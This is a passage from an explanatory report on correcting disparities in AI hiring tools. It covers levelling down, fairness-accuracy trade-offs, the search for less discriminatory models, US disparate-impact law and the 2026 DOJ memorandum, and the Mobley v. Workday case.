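The developer can also keep the model as it is and change the score applicants need to pass. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer could rank the women by score and lower their cutoff until 400 of them pass. This is the easiest correction to calculate, but it requires the employer to know each applicant's sex and to hold men and women to different standards. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes this illegal in American hiring by forbidding employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex.

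Lowering the cutoff for everyone avoids this problem. In the earlier example, lowering it to the median score led the tool to recommend 550 men and 450 women, a ratio of 0.82, but required 120 more interviews.

### Levelling down

An employer can reach a ratio of 0.8 in several ways.

| Correction | Men recommended | Women recommended | Interviews | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 380 | 880 | 0.76 |
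| Recommend 20 more women | 500 | 400 | 900 | 0.80 |
| Replace 12 men with 12 women | 488 | 392 | 880 | 0.80 |
| Recommend 25 fewer men | 475 | 380 | 855 | 0.80 |

In the last row, 25 men lose an interview and no woman gains one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods reach equality by making the better-served group worse off, because they measure only the gap between groups. A hospital could close a gap in cancer detection by missing more cancers in the better-served group, and patients could die as a result.

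Levelling down can help the disadvantaged group. If the employer will hire ten people regardless, it raises women's share of the interviewees from 43.2% to 44.4%, so each woman's chance of a job rises slightly. A cancer patient, by contrast, gains nothing from another patient's missed diagnosis. Where selection is harmful, as in DUO's fraud checks, levelling down helps the more heavily selected group because fewer of them are selected.

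A certifier who sees only the corrected tool cannot tell which row of the table produced the 0.80. The certifier should therefore require the developer to keep the earlier version, run both versions on the same applicants and report:

- each group's selection rate and true positive rate before and after the correction
- how many people in each group gained or lost a recommendation
- the reason for any loss that did not make room for someone else

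Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose minimum rates for every group. For example, a certifier could require the tool to find at least 80% of the qualified men and at least 80% of the qualified women. A tool that found 99% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women would meet both minimums, so the certifier still needs a limit on the gap between the groups.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

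In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues give a theoretical argument that imposing a fairness rule can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an employer knows each applicant's true chance of being qualified and has a fixed number of interviews. It will interview the largest number of qualified people, on average, if it ranks everyone by that chance and applies one cutoff. A fairness rule cannot raise that number, and it lowers the number if it replaces someone on the list with someone less likely to be qualified.

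"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" uses the Broward County data to estimate how fairness constraints would affect violent crime if courts detained 30% of defendants. It estimates that, compared with a single risk cutoff for everyone, equal detention rates for Black and white defendants would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and equal false positive rates would raise it by 7%. Under equal detention rates, 17% of detained defendants would be low-risk people whom the single cutoff would have released.

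The argument proves that a correction can reduce the number of qualified interviewees, but the size of the loss depends on how quickly applicants' chances of being qualified fall near the cutoff. In the row where 12 women replace 12 men, if the men have a 50% chance of being qualified and the women 47%, the employer can expect to lose about a third of one qualified interviewee, out of 640. The expected loss is much larger with the three-score tool described earlier, which recommends 600 men and 400 women. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 with the same number of interviews means replacing 45 men who scored 60% with 45 women who scored 5%, and the employer would lose about 25 of its 750 qualified interviewees.

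Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) measured the cost in real public programmes in *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*. They studied four uses of prediction:

- offering mental health support to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- choosing which apartment buildings to inspect in San José, California
- finding students in El Salvador who might drop out
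- finding school projects that might fail to raise money on an American crowdfunding site

Each programme could help only a limited number, from 500 people in the jail project to 10,000 students in El Salvador. The researchers kept the length of the list fixed and chose a separate cutoff for each group, so that the programme reached the same share of those in need in every group. This greatly reduced the disparities, with a negligible loss in the share of listed cases that needed help. The result held for different list lengths and time periods.

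The two studies are compatible. Rodolfa and colleagues worked with short lists and many similar candidates just below the cutoff, and they equalised true positive rates, which often reduces performance less than equalising selection rates does. In the lending test by Hardt and colleagues, for example, equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) reduced the lender's profit much less than equal selection rates (demographic parity) did. An employer should expect a larger loss in performance when the groups' base rates differ widely, when it requires equal selection rates, or when few candidates are close to the cutoff.

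The theoretical argument also assumes that the model already makes the best possible predictions. A developer who collects better data on women can reduce both the gap and the number of errors. Cen and colleagues found a related pattern when they calculated the lowest possible loss for each size of gap. The loss fell as they allowed a larger gap, but rose again beyond a certain point. Past that point, narrowing the gap makes a model more accurate.

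### Accuracy against biased labels

If the records are wrong, a correction can appear to reduce accuracy while actually improving it. Suppose the correction leads the employer to recommend 20 more women, 8 of whom are qualified according to its records. By those records, the tool was right about 12 of these women before the correction and is right about 8 now, a loss of four correct decisions. But if past managers underrated four of the other 12, then 12 of the 20 are qualified, and the tool has gained four correct decisions.

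Blum and Stangl proved in 2019 that, under certain kinds of bias in the training data, a model trained to satisfy equal opportunity on those data is also the most accurate model for the true outcomes. This does not excuse every loss of measured accuracy, so a developer who relies on it should have evidence that the labels understate one group's true outcomes, such as the medical records that Obermeyer and colleagues compared with health costs.

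### Equally accurate models with different gaps

If the employer recommends 20 more women and 10 of them are qualified, the tool still makes 400 errors on the 2,000 applicants, so its accuracy stays at 80%. Its impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.80. The corrected tool may therefore be a less discriminatory alternative to the original.

Such alternatives exist because accuracy measures how many errors a model makes, not whom they affect. Two models can each be wrong about a different set of 400 people. A developer can produce such models by changing the inputs, the settings or even the random numbers used in training.

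Cen and colleagues describe three steps that US courts follow in disparate impact cases. First, the claimant shows that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant loses unless they can show that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

Deciding what counts as an alternative takes judgement. The tool above is as accurate as the original but requires 20 more interviews, and an employer with few recruiters might reasonably object. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely quantitative definition cannot work and that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a strict definition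 for statistical tests, under which the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. This excludes levelling down, because a model that became less accurate for men would not qualify. The test starts from the hypothesis that no alternative exists, so a small sample favours the existing model.

### How to search for an alternative

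A developer can search as follows:

1. Set the lowest acceptable performance and choose the measure of the gap.
2. Train many models with different inputs, settings and penalties.
3. Discard the models that perform too poorly.
4. Choose the remaining model with the smallest gap.
5. Test it on applicants whose data played no part in the search.

The last step matters because the best of many models will look good partly by luck. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model of all is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They also provide evidence that this limit is weak in practice, so it does not excuse a developer from searching for a less discriminatory model.

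A developer cannot keep retraining a model forever in search of a smaller gap. If each retraining is like a random draw, the chance that the 101st model has a smaller gap than the first 100 is about 1%, but that figure does not show how much smaller the gap might be. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability on the improvement further retraining could bring. A developer could use this limit to show a court or certifier that the remaining improvement is too small to justify more work. The limit applies to repeating the same kind of training and is little guide to what better data or a different label might achieve.

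### Estimating what a larger model could achieve

A rejected applicant who sues has a harder task than the developer, because training an alternative to a large commercial model can cost more than the claim is worth. Cen and colleagues therefore propose that the claimant train small models and use them to estimate what a large one could do.

Their method relies on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how results change as models grow. For a gap of size Δ, a model with N adjustable parameters and D training records, it has the form

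lowest loss = constant + C₂ ÷ N^C₃ + C₂ ÷ D^C₄ + f(Δ)

The function f describes how the loss depends on the gap. According to the formula, a larger model or dataset lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The claimant trains small models with different penalties to estimate the formula's seven constants, then enters the sizes of the employer's model and training data.

Suppose the small models can reach a loss of 0.55 with a gap of 0.12, or a loss of 0.56 with a gap of 0.06. If the employer's larger scale lowers both losses by 0.05, a large model could reach a loss of 0.51 with a gap of 0.06. If the employer's model has a loss of 0.51 and a gap of 0.12, an alternative with the same loss and half the gap should exist.

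Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. For each of several model sizes, they tried 100 penalty weights and trained three models per weight. The predicted curves closely matched the results, even though the data broke the theory's assumption that group membership is independent of the other features. However, several sets of constants fitted the same results and could give different predictions for a much larger model.

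Cen and colleagues calculate that seven small models could be enough. But fitting seven unknown constants to seven results leaves no data to check the fit, so a claimant would be wise to train more. The experiments did not vary the amount of data or use real applicants, and the formula covers only demographic parity. The researchers do not know whether courts would accept such an estimate, but they suggest it could at least support a request for access to the model itself.

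### Is the correction itself discrimination?

In the United States, opponents of disparate-impact law argue that it pushes employers into disparate treatment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids an employer to treat anyone worse because of race or sex.
2. An employer that changes a selection method to alter the racial balance of the results acts because of race.
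3. The change takes opportunities from people who would otherwise have had them.
4. So the correction is disparate treatment of those people.
5. The government may not press employers to discriminate.
6. So the law may not hold employers liable for unequal results alone.

The federal government now defends this view in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memorandum of 9 June to the head of the EEOC. The memorandum relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) for the second premise. In that case, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The memorandum goes further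 than the ruling, claiming that even race-neutral actions, "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance, constitute intentional discrimination".

Supporters of disparate-impact law can reply that *Ricci* concerned people who had already taken the exam. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Choosing between two models before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than throwing out its results. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that developers can take race into account in building a fairer model without treating any individual differently because of race.

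Whether the third premise holds depends on how the model is corrected. Recommending 20 more women takes no interviews away from men, but replacing 12 men does. Even then, the men had no right to be assessed by the first model the developer happened to build, particularly if another was equally accurate.

Supporters also say the conclusion misdescribes current law. Employers are not liable for unequal results alone, since they can defend a practice that is job-related and has no less discriminatory alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that this defence is so burdensome that employers adjust their results by race to avoid needing it. The EEOC's guidelines list 19 to 34 essential items of documentation for each kind of study that can justify a test. The burden is real, but Congress could reduce it without making the defence succeed almost automatically.

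The argument is strong against setting separate cutoffs for each group, but much weaker against correcting a misleading label or removing an irrelevant input for everyone.

### What the memorandum would leave of the law

The Office of Legal Counsel does not reject all disparate-impact claims under Title VII. It reads the law as a way of exposing probable intentional discrimination and sets three limits:

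- The employer has to show only that the practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar requirements count as job-related unless the claimant proves otherwise.
- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative with less impact would be equally effective, including in cost.

Under these limits, an employer could easily defend a rule requiring five unbroken years of experience. A claimant would need to show that another rule, such as five years in total, predicts performance just as well and costs no more.

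The third limit makes the search for equally accurate models more important. According to the memorandum, refusing an alternative that has no drawbacks can support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But under the memorandum's reasoning, an employer that adopts the alternative to reduce a racial disparity might also be acting because of race, and the memorandum does not resolve this conflict.

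The DOJ opinion is also only the executive branch's view. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that it neither changes Title VII nor stops private lawsuits. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court declined to decide the constitutional question.

### Federal retreat and state resistance

President Trump had begun the retreat in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Agencies can stop enforcing a statute even though an executive order cannot repeal it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact as a theory of liability.

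On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that removes the "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group, both represented by the Center, filed another on 29 October, according to the Center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

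Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, and many states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states call disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and say that federal memoranda cannot change state law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. Since 1 October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

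California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are the most directly relevant to certification. They allow anti-bias testing, or its absence, to be considered as evidence in a discrimination case, along with the quality of the test and the employer's response to the result.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software remains undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully more than 100 times to employers that used its software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined.

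*Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Law360) reports that Workday also failed to get the claims under California law dismissed. The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) describes the request on behalf of Black applicants in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge, in two filings, to refuse these classes and break up the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from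 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

That comparison is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer. A proper test would compare selection rates by group with and without the features. The data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not run that test for the age claim. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide who can sue together but will not rule on whether the software discriminates.

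The June memorandum does not cover age claims, which arise under a different statute, and it does not bind the judge on the race and sex claims.

### What this changes for voluntary certification

No federal measure described here prohibits a company from testing its software for disparities, but Bloomberg Government reports that the memorandum has made employers less sure whether to keep testing. A test creates a record that claimants may later obtain, and a correction may now bring a complaint from people who say it disadvantages them.

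Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has kept outcome testing in its voluntary standard for AI financial products despite the CFPB's rule. It argues that a company that never tests cannot know whether it discriminates, and so cannot in good faith deny discriminating intentionally. It also warns that a company that finds a proxy for race and keeps using it strengthens the case against itself. A company should therefore decide before a test how it will respond to a bad result.

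American certifiers now have to be more careful about which corrections they demand. A certificate that requires a minimum impact ratio gives the developer a reason to adjust results by race or sex until the tool passes, which is the conduct the memorandum condemns. A certifier can instead report the ratio and require a documented search for equally effective models before the tool goes into use. The developer should apply one cutoff to everyone, correct faulty labels, remove inputs it cannot justify, and record the job-related reason for each change. These steps are easier to defend under the memorandum's interpretation of federal law, and they also produce evidence of testing, which is relevant under California's regulations.
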